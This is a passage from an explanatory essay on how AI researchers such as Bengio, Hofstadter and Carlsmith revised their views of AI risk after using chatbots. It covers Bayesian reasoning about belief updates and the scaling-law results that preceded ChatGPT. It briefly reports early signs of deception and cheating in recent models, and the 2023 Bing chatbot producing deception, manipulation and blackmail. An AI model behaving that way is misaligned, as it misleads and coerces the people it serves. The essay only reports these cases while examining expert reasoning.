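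His account of when he recognized the danger has also changed. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that he started to understand the possibility of catastrophe about three years earlier, although he had read and evaluated Russell's book in 2019. He seems to use "understand" to mean that the idea began to trouble him. He told Fortune that he had felt "desperate" because he did not know how to fix the problem, and that he became more optimistic once he thought he had found a technical approach that might work. So his worry eased over those three years, even as AI kept improving, because his view of the conditional risk had changed.

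By 2026 he also relied much less on impressions. He told Silicon Valley Girl that he was "fairly agnostic about timelines" and preferred to look at measurements. His example was a curve from the nonprofit METR, which rates software tasks by how long they take a human engineer and tracks the longest ones that AI can do. Bengio took half an hour as the starting point and a doubling every seven months. Five years of that is about 8.6 doublings, which gives

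0.5 hours × 2^8.6 ≈ 190 hours,

or nearly five weeks of full-time work. He called this human level.

Bengio now points to experiments as evidence of the danger itself. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* quotes his remark in 2026 that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", and lists early signs of deception and cheating among the worrying abilities of recent models. Such evidence bears on whether capable AI would act against people. Bengio didn't have it in 2023, and he couldn't have got it by chatting with GPT-4 about ordinary subjects.

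### Hofstadter's trick questions

Bengio still thinks that using a chatbot settles some arguments. He told Hampson that people who say computers don't understand language "haven't played with them". But Douglas Hofstadter had used one a good deal by 2022, and the experience had convinced him that it understood nothing.

Hofstadter, a professor at Indiana University, is best known for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book about how a mind could arise from parts that have no mind. He had no part in founding deep learning and criticized it for years. His own research was on subtler aspects of thought, such as how people see analogies. He always held that a machine could think in principle, but he expected it to need an architecture about as complex as a brain.

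In *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, a 2022 essay for The Economist, Hofstadter describes how he and a colleague, David Bender, invented absurd questions for GPT-3, then the best-known language model. They asked when someone had transported the Golden Gate Bridge across Egypt for the second time, and GPT-3 answered October 2016. When they asked what fried eggs eat for breakfast, it answered that they typically eat toast and fruit. It also answered that the Andromeda galaxy would break into an infinite number of parts if someone dropped a grain of salt on it.

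Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea. He concluded that GPT-3 had no concepts behind its words, only a huge amount of absorbed text. He argued that most users missed this because they asked easy questions whose answers were already on the internet.

Hofstadter was right that someone who wants to know whether a program understands bridges should ask something that no website answers. But his test was flawed because GPT-3 had learned to continue text in a likely way, and a matter-of-fact question in a document is usually followed by a matter-of-fact answer. Other users soon told GPT-3 in advance that some questions would be nonsense and that it should answer those with "yo be real". It then rejected many of the nonsense questions.

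The warning makes the task easier. Suppose a model starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000 that a question is nonsense. To raise that to 80%, it needs wording that is about 40,000 times as common in nonsense questions as in sensible ones. If the warning has already raised the probability to one in three, wording that is eight times as common is enough, and a few crude clues might provide that. In one trial GPT-3 also dismissed a sensible question about who President Harding's great-grandparents were. Hofstadter had shown that GPT-3 would not object to nonsense without a warning, but neither his test nor those in which it did object showed whether it had concepts.

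### What he said a year later

Hofstadter was in a very different mood in *Doug Hofstadter*, Kim's podcast episode from June 2023. He said he thought about AI practically all the time and that it depressed him in a way he had not felt for years. He expected machines to become far more intelligent than people and as incomprehensible to us "as we are to cockroaches". Asked how soon, he said that part of him thought five years, part thought 20, and part had no idea.

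He also argued that symbols have meaning when they consistently track things in the world over a long time, and that chatbots' words were increasingly doing this. He therefore felt he had to grant them meaning. He reasoned that meaning implied ideas, ideas implied thinking, and thinking implied some degree of consciousness. He called this a slippery slope and said nobody knew how far down it the chatbots were.

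Hofstadter still noticed mistakes. He had recently come across a ChatGPT proof that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, which fails at n = 1. In 2022 he had treated absurd answers as signs that the programs were empty underneath, but now he treated them as faults that were becoming rarer. The newer programs did make fewer mistakes, so some change of view was reasonable, but much of the change came from how he interpreted mistakes.

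The design of the programs also surprised Hofstadter. Language models are feed-forward, meaning that signals pass through the layers in one direction, whereas a brain is full of loops. He had built his theory of the self on loops, and he said he would never have expected deep thinking from a network without them. The contrast is smaller than he made it sound, because only the calculation of a single token runs strictly one way. Each token then goes back into the input, so producing a long answer does involve a kind of loop.

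His two statements don't quite contradict each other. The essay's forecast of "at least decades" was for a machine that knows itself as well as a person does, and he asked readers not to hold him to it. The five or 20 years he mentioned to Kim were for machines overtaking human intelligence. Still, he told her that his whole system of beliefs was collapsing, which readers of the essay a year earlier would not have expected.

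### A fear that began with chess and Chopin

Hofstadter told Kim about a series of shocks that went back about 20 years or more, from chess and Go to translation and finally poetry. He didn't describe any one conversation with a chatbot that changed his mind. He also mentioned seeing an interview in which Hinton expressed some regret about his life's work.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and former student of Hofstadter's, had already described this fear in *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019), which opens with it, according to Skeptic's review. In May 2014, Mitchell went with Hofstadter to a meeting where he told about 20 Google engineers that he was terrified. Several of them had gone into AI because of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

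In that book Hofstadter had predicted that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it had general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue, which could do nothing but play chess, beat the world champion in 1997. He had been even surer about music. Then the composer David Cope wrote EMI, a program that imitated the styles of great composers. Hofstadter played one of its Chopin-style mazurkas on his piano and was deeply troubled. By 2002 he had also arranged for a pianist to perform an EMI mazurka and a little-known one by Chopin at the Eastman School of Music, where many of the faculty mistook the program's piece for Chopin's.

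Hofstadter was shaken by a firsthand encounter with a program, EMI, but it was not a language model. His fear also differed from Hinton's and Bengio's. Mitchell explains that he feared creativity would turn out to be easy to mechanize, more than he feared malicious machines. He told her that if a small chip could match a mind like Chopin's, "it would destroy my sense of what humanity is about". The engineers seemed baffled. Mitchell, who had known him for decades, wasn't alarmed either, and thought human-level AI was more than a century away.

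The book puts the 2022 essay in a different light, because Hofstadter wrote the essay eight years after telling Google he was terrified, yet it contains hardly a trace of terror. On a podcast from 1 November 2022, four weeks before ChatGPT came out, Mitchell said that language models obviously disturbed Hofstadter and that he wasn't sure what to think. Perhaps he looked for hollowness in GPT-3 because he badly wanted to find it. If so, its silly answers reassured him, as the belief that the danger was far off had reassured Bengio, and he lost that comfort when the answers improved. This is speculation, but the record does show that his published opinions were a poor guide to his fears, which began well before 2023.

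### The language researchers

Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter were all famous men in their late fifties or older. Quanta Magazine (2025) offers a wider sample, an oral history in which 19 current and former researchers in natural language processing, the attempt to get computers to handle human language, describe how language models changed their field. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI said that when ChatGPT came out, many of the problems researchers were working on disappeared "in a day". At a big conference a week after the release, people asked whether it would be the last.

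GPT-3 had already shocked several of these researchers in 2020. Christopher Potts, who chairs the linguistics department at Stanford, got access through his research group and set out to show his colleagues that it was "a party trick". He expected it to fail logic questions, which would show that it had only memorized text. After several tries, he had to admit he was wrong.

Potts's encounter comes closest to a proper test because he remembers expecting a definite result and seeing the opposite. Hofstadter, by contrast, got the answers he was hoping for. Potts's account would be stronger if it included his questions and if there were a record from 2020 of his prediction, since he told the story about five years later.

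Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tested GPT-3 on the topics of his recent students' dissertations. It seemed he could now reproduce a student's five years of work in a month, and he calls what followed a "career-existential crisis". He didn't predict ChatGPT, but he was prepared when it came. Bengio's essay doesn't mention GPT-3. If Bengio had tested it similarly in 2020, he might have been surprised two years sooner.

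Sam Bowman became worried because of trends in data, without any such experience. At New York University, he checked the results that teams submitted to a public ranking of language-processing programs, which gave him an unusually close view of their progress. He noticed that improvements increasingly came from applying old or simple ideas at a larger scale. Most of his colleagues assumed that progress would need new breakthroughs, but Bowman concluded that scale would lead to powerful general systems and that the stakes would rise. He later joined Anthropic.

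Some encounters were misleading, or could easily have been. Shortly after ChatGPT's release, a student handed the Princeton linguist Christiane Fellbaum a paper with her name on it and said he had questions about it. She leafed through it and saw nothing wrong, but ChatGPT had written it. By her own account the student "totally fooled" her, though she had ten minutes before class and did not read every line. The episode showed that ChatGPT could produce something that looked like her work at a glance, but not whether it could do work like hers.

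Others used the models without becoming worried. Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen said she wasn't concerned, because she didn't think anyone had solved language. Yejin Choi, now at Stanford, had found GPT-3's common sense "about two-thirds good" and was excited by it. In late 2023 she reported that the latest GPT models became very bad at multiplication when the numbers had three or four digits. She said some people reacted as if she had hurt their baby. Emily Bender of the University of Washington has argued since 2020 that a program trained only on the form of language cannot grasp its meaning, and she regards the turn to chatbots as a dead end.

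Most of the distress in the oral history concerns careers. Doctoral students formed support groups because their thesis topics had vanished. People can evidently be shocked by what a model can do and worry about their jobs but not about extinction. Julian Michael went further and became an AI alignment researcher, working on getting AI to do what people intend. He says GPT-3 was "more visceral" than earlier systems. He connects this with the ELIZA effect, named after a simple 1960s chatbot, which is people's tendency to attribute a mind to any program that talks. He evidently felt the effect despite knowing about it.

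### Who gets interviewed

These accounts don't show how common such changes of mind were, because newspapers have little reason to interview an expert who found ChatGPT about as good as expected. If 1,000 specialists tried a chatbot, 40 might become much more worried, another 40 might become less worried, and 920 might hardly change their views. If newspapers then interviewed 20 of the first group, readers would hear from 20 alarmed experts and learn nothing about the other 960.

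Journalists call skeptics as well as converts. Bender, who was as dismissive of chatbots as anybody, counted just five workdays between January and June 2023 on which no one from the media contacted her. The press wants people with strong opinions on either side, so the people it leaves out are mostly in the middle. Quanta's sample is slanted in a different way. It includes people who were unimpressed, but *I wrote an oral history of how LLMs ate NLP, AMA*, a post in the reporter's newsletter, Curious For Living, describes the article as the story of how language models "locusted their way through" the field, and researchers whose work went on undisturbed would not have fitted that story very well.

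Individual cases can still refute sweeping claims. Bowman's case shows that an expert could see powerful systems coming from the published results alone, and Potts's case shows that a hands-on test could overturn an expert's confident prediction. Such cases are much weaker evidence about causes. Bengio can report that he changed his mind after using ChatGPT, but he can't know what he would have thought if he had only read about it. During the same months he was also reading about GPT-4, pursuing his own research and watching companies race each other.

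The selection problem does not apply to Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, who won their award years before ChatGPT existed and so were not chosen for their reactions to it. Hinton and Bengio became alarmed. LeCun, who had ample opportunity to use language models at Meta, did not. Fortune (2023) reported that his position had changed little in four years and quoted him asking, "Why slow down the progress of knowledge and science?" Three people are too few to estimate a rate, but LeCun's case shows that an expert could know these systems thoroughly, and according to Bengio even shorten his timeline, without coming to fear them.

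## What probability theory says about learning from an encounter

Experts can reasonably react differently to the same chatbot, because what they should learn from it depends on what they already believed and how much of its behavior they expected. Probability theory makes this relationship exact.

Philosophers call the probability that a person gives to a claim their credence in it. Bayes' theorem, named after the 18th-century minister Thomas Bayes, gives the credence someone should have in a hypothesis H after observing some evidence E:

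P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) ÷ P(E).

P(E) is the probability the person gave the evidence E before seeing it. Since P(E given H) can't exceed 1, seeing E can multiply their credence in the hypothesis H by at most 1 ÷ P(E).

Suppose that in 2021 a researcher gives a 10% chance to human-level AI within 20 years. She has read the published results and is 90% sure that a chatbot will be able to explain jokes by 2023. When one does, her estimate for human-level AI can rise from 10% to 11% at most. Suppose instead that she had given such a chatbot only a 10% chance overall, but a 50% chance if human-level AI was less than 20 years away. Seeing one explain jokes should then raise her estimate for human-level AI from 10% to 50%. How much Hinton and Bengio could learn from chatbots therefore depends partly on how well published trends had predicted the chatbots' abilities.

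A person's credence today must also equal the average of the credences she might hold later, each weighted by its probability. In *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, Zollman and Dorst (2024) describe someone with an even chance of learning a certain fact. If she learns it, her credence in some event will be 0.6, and otherwise it will be 0.2, so her credence today should be 0.4. If it were lower, she would be ignoring what she already knows about how the evidence is likely to change her credence.

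People can still sometimes predict which way their beliefs will move. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should expect to become surer. Their confidence has a 99% chance of rising one point to certainty and a 1% chance of falling 99 points to zero, so the average change is zero.

### Carlsmith's head and gut

In May 2023 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied this rule to people's reactions to GPT-4, including his own. He had noticed that whenever a better model came out, many people who played with it became much more worried about AI. This made sense if they hadn't expected AI to improve so fast, but anyone who had seen the progress coming should have been worried already.

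When Carlsmith first heard about the risk in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. He later read *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the subject, and found the argument strong enough to take seriously, but he felt no fear and couldn't picture what would happen. He asked someone at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group where he worked for a time, how to imagine AI killing people, and they answered "whirling knives".

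He says he accepted the argument intellectually, but his gut still expected life to go on as normal. For years he thought his lack of fear might be a sign that something was wrong with the argument. He now trusts that lack of fear less, because people often fail to feel things they know. A young man going to war may say that he expects the trenches to be horrible and some of his friends to die, and still be shocked when it happens. Everyone knows they will die, and a healthy person's lack of dread isn't evidence otherwise, but some people only take it in when a doctor shows them the scans.

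Something similar happened to Carlsmith with language models. He knew about scaling laws, the formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, data and computing power, and he expected rapid improvement. But part of him was still surprised when he first used one of the latest models. In April 2023 he read about an experiment in which researchers put 25 AI characters into a simulated village, where they organized a Valentine's Day party. He felt more inclined to think that he was living in a simulation too, even though a friend had told him months earlier that such things were coming and he hadn't doubted it.

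Carlsmith calls this "noticing your non-confusion", a phrase he credits to Trevor Levin. It means realizing that you had already predicted an event that feels like a revelation. His experience shows that a chatbot can make a known trend feel real even to someone who follows the field closely. He adds that seeing what you expected can still be evidence if you weren't certain of it, but by the formula above, the effect should be small.

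### 42%, 18% and 50%

Carlsmith gives a worked example about a then-hypothetical model that he calls GPT-6. Someone is 80% sure that it will be "scary smart". If it is, they put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their credence in catastrophe today should be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

But GPT-6 is a long way off, and the person finds it hard to feel alarmed about something so abstract. When they try to imagine a frighteningly capable model, they put the chance of catastrophe at only 20%. They then get

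0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%.

Later GPT-6 arrives and frightens them, and their credence jumps from 18% to 50%. They had thought it 80% likely that GPT-6 would arrive in this form, so its arrival should have multiplied their credence by at most 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25, raising it to no more than 22.5%. Instead, it nearly tripled. A person who started at 42% could have reached 50% without exceeding this limit.

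Such a person would also make bad bets. Carlsmith imagines asking them to sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens. The sale will go through only if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart. They expect the ticket to be worth $20 in that case, so they agree. When the time comes, they think it is worth $50 and have to sell it for $30. (Carlsmith sets aside the problem of how anyone would collect.)

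The averaging rule also limits how likely a large change of mind can be. Suppose there is a probability p that someone's credence will rise to x times its present level. Credences can't be negative, so the average of their possible future credences is at least p × x times the present one. That average must equal the present credence, so p can't be more than 1/x. People should never think their credence is more than 50% likely to double, or more than 10% likely to rise tenfold.

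This rule is hard to satisfy for anyone who gives a tiny probability. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at one in five million. Anyone who holds that estimate should think there is at most a one in 50,000 chance that it will ever rise to 1%. Carlsmith asks whether people who would move to 1% after seeing a good GPT-6 had really thought a good GPT-6 was that unlikely. Confident pessimists have the same problem, since someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should think there is at most a 1% chance that their estimate will ever drop to 99%.

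The rule also applies to Bengio. By one account, he had estimated that human-level AI was 20 to 100 years away, and in August 2023 he was at least 90% sure that it would come within 20. He had not attached a probability to the old range. If he had thought there was a 5% chance of human-level AI in under 20 years, his credence rose at least 18-fold, and beforehand he should have expected at most a one in 18 chance of seeing evidence that strong. Perhaps ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the work in his own laboratory were that surprising together. If not, either his old estimate was too confident or his new one is.

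Carlsmith found an error of this sort in his own work. In a 2021 report he had put a 65% chance on advanced AI agents by 2070 and a 5% chance on catastrophe by the same date. Dividing 5% by 65% gives about an 8% risk of catastrophe if such agents arrive by then. He was therefore predicting that, faced with machines that outdid people at science, strategy and persuasion, he would feel 92% sure of survival. When he imagined the situation properly, without having encountered such a machine, he realized he would be much more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

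By his own rule, he should have thought it less than 50% likely that his estimate would double, and he isn't sure he had received enough new evidence to justify the change. He decided that the old number had been wrong and that it was best to say "oops". Keeping a new estimate close to an old one for consistency would only preserve the mistake. He also warns against taking such numbers too literally. In a dialogue he made up, someone is pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato and answers one in 10^50, then a moment later one in 10^40. The second number is ten billion times the first, but the person hasn't received nearly enough new evidence to justify that increase.

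### When growing worry is reasonable

Some people should expect to become more worried. Carlsmith takes an example from the AI researcher Katja Grace, in which you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will tell you so. If there is one, you think it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you. Your risk of death is

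0.8 × 10% = 8%.

You will probably reach the one-mile point without seeing the sign, and your estimate of the risk will then be 10%. There is a 20% chance that you will see the sign, and your estimate will then fall to zero. The weighted average is still 8%, so you break no rule of probability by expecting to become more afraid of something that probably won't happen.

Many people might reasonably believe that human-level AI will probably arrive this century and will probably turn out fine. They are watching for a long stall in progress. As each new model arrives on schedule, a stall becomes less likely, and they should worry a little more. But someone who sees no stall and jumps to a 50% chance of disaster must also have changed their mind about how dangerous human-level AI would be, and the lack of a stall gave them no reason to do that.

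The example also assumes that nobody upstream can hear how big the waterfall is. Carlsmith expects at least some early clues about how dangerous AI will be, and he thinks people must let them raise or lower their concern. He recalls overhearing someone in 2018 who would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical arguments for comfort.

### Which part of the risk a chatbot can inform

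The boat example separates the chance of a waterfall from the chance that it is deadly. Similarly, the overall risk from AI is the chance that the capability arrives multiplied by the conditional risk, meaning the risk if it does arrive. Since the chance of arrival can't exceed 1, someone who learns only about capability from a chatbot can't raise their overall estimate above the conditional risk they already accepted. Carlsmith's 2021 estimate was 65% times roughly 8%. If he had become certain that advanced agents were coming, his estimate would have risen only to about 8%. He ended up above 10%, so he must have raised the conditional risk as well.

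Bengio already believed that human-level AI would pose a substantial risk if it were built, so a shorter timeline was enough to alarm him. Someone who thought human-level AI was near but easy to control would have had much less reason for alarm after using the same chatbot.

People can learn something about a chatbot's capability from a pleasant conversation with it, but almost nothing about the conditional risk, because companies train chatbots to be pleasant. The relevant measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a friendly reply is 90% likely if later, more capable systems will be dangerous, and 95% likely if they will be safe. The ratio is about 0.95, so someone who thought the chance of danger was 10% should lower it to about 9.5%.

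Rarer behavior can be more informative. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced what Carlsmith describes as deception, manipulation and blackmail. He considered this bad news, though not the kind of deception that worries him most. He was also troubled by AutoGPT and by how enthusiastically Microsoft's chief executive announced a race with Google. Those two events are some evidence of how people will handle capable AI, which affects the conditional risk, but a researcher could learn about them from a newspaper.

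### Learning from facts one already knows

The argument so far applies to ideal reasoners, who see everything that follows from what they know. Real people don't, so someone who has all the trend data may still learn something from an encounter.

Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, describes a famous case. In the 19th century, astronomers discovered that the point at which Mercury comes closest to the sun shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory could explain. In 1915 Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity explained the difference, and other physicists found this very persuasive. But they already knew about the shift. If they were certain of it, then P(E) and P(E given H) were both 1, and Bayes' theorem gives

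P(H given E) = P(H) × 1 ÷ 1 = P(H).

On this calculation, the physicists should not have changed their minds at all. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence.

Glymour doubts that there is a credence the physicists would have had if they hadn't known about the shift, which they could use instead of their actual one. Urbain Le Verrier first calculated the shift in the middle of the nineteenth century, Simon Newcomb got a substantially larger value around 1890, and Eric Doolittle confirmed Newcomb's result by a different method only in 1912. Belief in the shift grew gradually, so there is no obvious earlier moment whose credence the physicists could use. A specialist who had read about language models paper by paper would have the same trouble working out what she thought beforehand.

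Daniel Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, gave a better answer in 1983. He argued that the physicists did learn something in 1915, namely that Einstein's theory entailed the shift. The standard theory of probability cannot represent this discovery because it assumes that a rational person knows every logical truth. Garber considers this assumption absurd, because not knowing the smallest prime number above a million is no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds. He proposes treating "this theory entails that fact" as another uncertain statement with its own probability. When people discover that it is true, they update on it as they would on any other evidence.

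Hinton's argument about copies fits this pattern. He had known for decades that identical digital networks could share what they learned. Suppose that in 2022 he saw a 10% chance that machines would surpass people within 20 years, and a 20% chance that shared learning provided a sound argument for that conclusion. Suppose also that he would raise the 10% to 30% if he learned the argument was sound, and lower it to 5% if he learned it wasn't. These invented numbers are consistent, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. If he then works through the argument and finds it sound, his credence should triple, even though he has learned no new fact about computers.

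The mathematician I. J. Good, thinking of computing machines, had already suggested that probabilities could change through calculation alone. A chess program may revise its estimate of White's chances as it looks further ahead, though nobody has moved a piece. This is also a natural way to describe a person changing their mind by thinking. Garber examines a version in which a person who finds that H entails E sets P(E given H) to 1 and then adjusts their other credences until they are consistent. He objects that this gives no guidance about whether H should become more or less probable. It also fails when E is already certain, which is the case at issue here, because P(E given H) is then already 1 and nothing needs adjusting.

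Garber's method has critics too. Howson argues that no solution of this kind works and that the classical theory could deal with old evidence all along. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* criticizes two later, more general versions as unsound or poorly motivated. Glymour accepts that discovering a connection between theory and evidence is what matters, but he doubts that credences explain much about it. People also can't give a probability to an argument they have never thought of. Still, these are disagreements about how to represent such learning, and Einstein's derivation remains a good example of it.

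Talking to a chatbot can prompt this kind of learning. A specialist may know the loss of every published model without having worked out what a model with that loss could do for her. Asking a few questions will show her, and may also make her reconsider an assumption, as GPT-4's reasoning did for Bengio. Some of what she learns is new evidence in the ordinary sense, because nobody could deduce every answer from the loss. Carlsmith also mentions Grace's suggestion that people can keep only some of their evidence in mind at once. If so, a striking answer might remind them of evidence they had been neglecting.

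Learning by reasoning can be hard to tell from shock, but someone who has learned this way should be able to write down the step they had missed. Other people can then check that step without having seen the chatbot. They can check Hinton's copying argument this way. PaLM's explanation of a joke is harder to judge, because its importance depends on whether explaining a joke requires understanding.

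People can also write down in advance how they expect to react. *Some of my predictable updates on AI*, written by a reader of Carlsmith's essay in October 2023, lists coming events and how far each should change the writer's mind. The writer expected to find AI agents alarming when they appeared and tried to allow for this beforehand. If Google's forthcoming Gemini model turned out much better than GPT-4, the writer planned to become slightly more confident in short timelines. If Hinton had made a list like this in 2021, with a probability next to "explains a joke", we would know how surprised he should have been.

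### The fear of flying

Carlsmith wants people to feel today some of the fear they expect to feel later. This is good advice only if the later fear will be reasonable, and he gives an example where it won't be. People with a phobia of flying know that a crash will seem much more likely once they are on the plane, but that gives them no reason to think flying is more dangerous beforehand.

Philosophers have raised many similar objections to the averaging rule, which Bas van Fraassen named Reflection. van Fraassen (1995) compares most of them to the story of Ulysses, who knew in advance that the Sirens' song would rob him of his judgment. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, discusses an imaginary drug that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who is about to take it shouldn't become 99% sure now. Briggs proves that the rule holds for people who are certain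 that they will respond correctly to true evidence. Everyone else should correct for the error they expect:

credence today, on the assumption that one will later hold credence r = r − D,

where D is how far one expects r to exceed what the evidence will support. For the drug, D is nearly the whole 99%.

The same correction applies to Carlsmith's GPT-6 example. If the 50% felt on meeting the model is fully justified, D is zero and today's credence should be 42%. If 10 of the 50 points are panic, today's credence should be 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%. If 30 of them are panic, it should be 18%, which Carlsmith presented as a mistake. His example therefore doesn't show that the person at 18% is wrong about the danger, because that depends on D, which the mathematics doesn't determine.

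Carlsmith trusts his future self for two main reasons. His future self will have much more data, and people close to something are better at what he calls "realization rather than belief". For example, a journalist may know the exact number of casualties in a war, but Carlsmith trusts a soldier to know what a casualty is.

The nervous passenger also has more data than someone at home. He can hear the engines and feel the turbulence, but so can passengers on flights that land safely. Extra data helps only if it would probably have been different had the danger been smaller. GPT-4's exam answers are evidence of capability, because a weaker model would have done worse. They are barely evidence that capable machines will turn against people, because an equally capable but harmless model would probably have given much the same answers.

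The soldier is an even less convincing example. He knows better than the journalist how terrible a casualty is, but he can't predict the number of casualties any more accurately. The passenger also vividly imagines a crash. People who realize how bad an outcome would be may have a good reason to do more to prevent it, but their realization isn't evidence that the outcome is more likely.

Carlsmith replies that AI is different because people may say "superintelligence" with almost nothing in mind, whereas everyone knows what a plane crash is. He had once failed to imagine that people would talk to intelligent machines in ordinary language. Someone with such a vague idea may not know what they are giving a probability to, and seeing a real system could improve their estimate. Airlines also have long safety records that show the phobia of flying is wrong, but no such record exists for machines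 smarter than people, so nobody can measure how exaggerated the fear of them is. Carlsmith admits that trusting that fear is "a judgment call".

He also accepts that the trust has to work both ways, so people's reactions should also count when they are less afraid than they expected. Sometimes people see a machine do what they had dreaded and feel little, because their daily lives haven't changed. A person who followed this policy strictly would have calmed down with Hofstadter in 2022, when GPT-3 was giving silly answers about the Golden Gate Bridge, and become alarmed with him a year later.

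### What onlookers could infer

Most people who read about Hinton and Bengio in 2023 had to decide how much two famous scientists' alarm should affect their own views. Carlsmith says that worried experts signing letters and leaving their jobs can justify more concern, but only if these events come as a surprise.

Suppose an expert has a 60% chance of becoming alarmed if AI really is dangerous, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 3. An onlooker who gave a 10% chance to danger should move to 25% after hearing that one such expert has become alarmed. After hearing that two have, each having decided independently, the onlooker should move to 50%.

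But Hinton and Bengio shared some of their evidence. If GPT-4 gave one of them a false impression, it could easily have given the other the same one. They could catch each other's mistakes in interpreting the shared evidence, but comparing their conclusions would not reveal that the evidence itself was misleading. In the extreme case, where anything that alarmed Hinton was certain to alarm Bengio, Bengio's change of mind would add nothing and the onlooker should stay at 25%.

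Each man also had his own research to draw on, so the two weren't quite that dependent on each other. Suppose that, once Hinton was alarmed, Bengio had a 90% chance of becoming alarmed too if AI was dangerous and a 70% chance if it wasn't. Bengio's alarm would then raise the onlooker's probability that AI is dangerous from 25% to 30%, compared with the 50% that two independent experts would justify.

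LeCun's calm is evidence too. With the same starting numbers, an expert has a 40% chance of staying calm if AI is dangerous and an 80% chance if it isn't, so his calm should halve the odds of danger. If all three men had judged independently, the onlooker would put the chance of danger at 33%. But LeCun had been looking at much the same technology as the other two, so the onlooker should discount his calm as well.

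People who had used GPT-4 themselves had even less to learn from hearing that it alarmed Hinton. They had already seen some of his evidence, so his reaction should change their views only to the extent that he could see something in it that they couldn't.

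## What published results had already shown before ChatGPT

By November 2022, anyone who followed the research closely had good reason to expect much better language models soon. Scaling laws predicted that a model's loss would keep falling as the model grew, and larger models had generally done better on tests. But nobody had a formula to predict which new abilities a lower loss would bring.

### Scaling laws

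The best-known scaling laws come from OpenAI. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and measured how well each one predicted text. They measured loss as the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 2.3 if the network gave that token a 10% chance and zero if it was certain.

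For networks with plenty of training text, the loss fell along a smooth curve:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 ÷ N)^0.076,

where N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that only encode the vocabulary and the positions of words. For the largest network in the experiment, the formula gives

(8.8 × 10^13 ÷ 1.5 × 10^9)^0.076 ≈ 2.30.

A few months later OpenAI published GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. For a network of that size, the formula gives

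(8.8 × 10^13 ÷ 1.75 × 10^11)^0.076 ≈ 1.60.

These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 10% and 20% for the right token, so a network more than 100 times as large should give the right token about twice the probability. GPT-3 would do somewhat worse, because the formula assumes longer training than GPT-3 received.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that making a network much deeper or wider changed its loss by only a few percent, as long as the number of parameters stayed the same. This gave anyone who thought that progress would depend on new designs reason to reconsider.

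Two years later a team at DeepMind found a mistake in the advice that came with the formulas. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that a laboratory with ten times the computing power should make its model 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Their formula counts both:

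L(N, D) = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β.

Here D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by having too little text.

To test this, the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Training each model took about the same computing power. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on the 57-subject test that OpenAI later gave to GPT-4, more than seven points above Gopher. Laboratories could evidently get much better models with the computing power they were already using. Anyone who judged progress by model size would have missed this, because Chinchilla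 was a quarter the size of Gopher.

### From GPT-3 to PaLM

A lower loss is of little interest unless it brings useful abilities. Brown, Mann and colleagues built GPT-3 partly to find out whether it does (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020). They reasoned that if loss kept falling smoothly as models grew, the ability to pick up a new task from a few examples might also keep improving.

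In this kind of learning, the user types several solved examples followed by an unsolved one, and the model continues the text without any change to its weights. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. The last score was the best reported for any system that couldn't look things up, including those trained specifically for the task. On most tasks, performance rose fairly smoothly with model size, and larger models gained more from the examples. People had difficulty telling GPT-3's news articles from human ones. But it still struggled with some reading comprehension tests and with judging whether one statement followed from another.

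Google's PaLM continued the trend in April 2022. Narang and Chowdhery reported its average score on 58 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests contributed by researchers. Each time the model grew by the same factor, its average score rose by about the same amount, with no sign of leveling off. The largest version scored higher than the average person who tried the same tasks.

PaLM also set a record on grade-school math problems that take several steps to solve. It scored 58%, up from the 55% scored by a version of GPT-3 that had been trained on 7,500 such problems and used a calculator and a separate program for checking answers. PaLM was shown eight worked examples, which led it to write out its own reasoning before answering, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. The announcement of PaLM also included its explanations of jokes.

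Bengio had believed that ordinary language models lacked something needed for deliberate reasoning. Google published these results, which were evidence against that view, almost a year before GPT-4 led him to doubt it. He could still have kept his view, since PaLM failed 42% of problems meant for children, but the results gave him a reason to be less sure.

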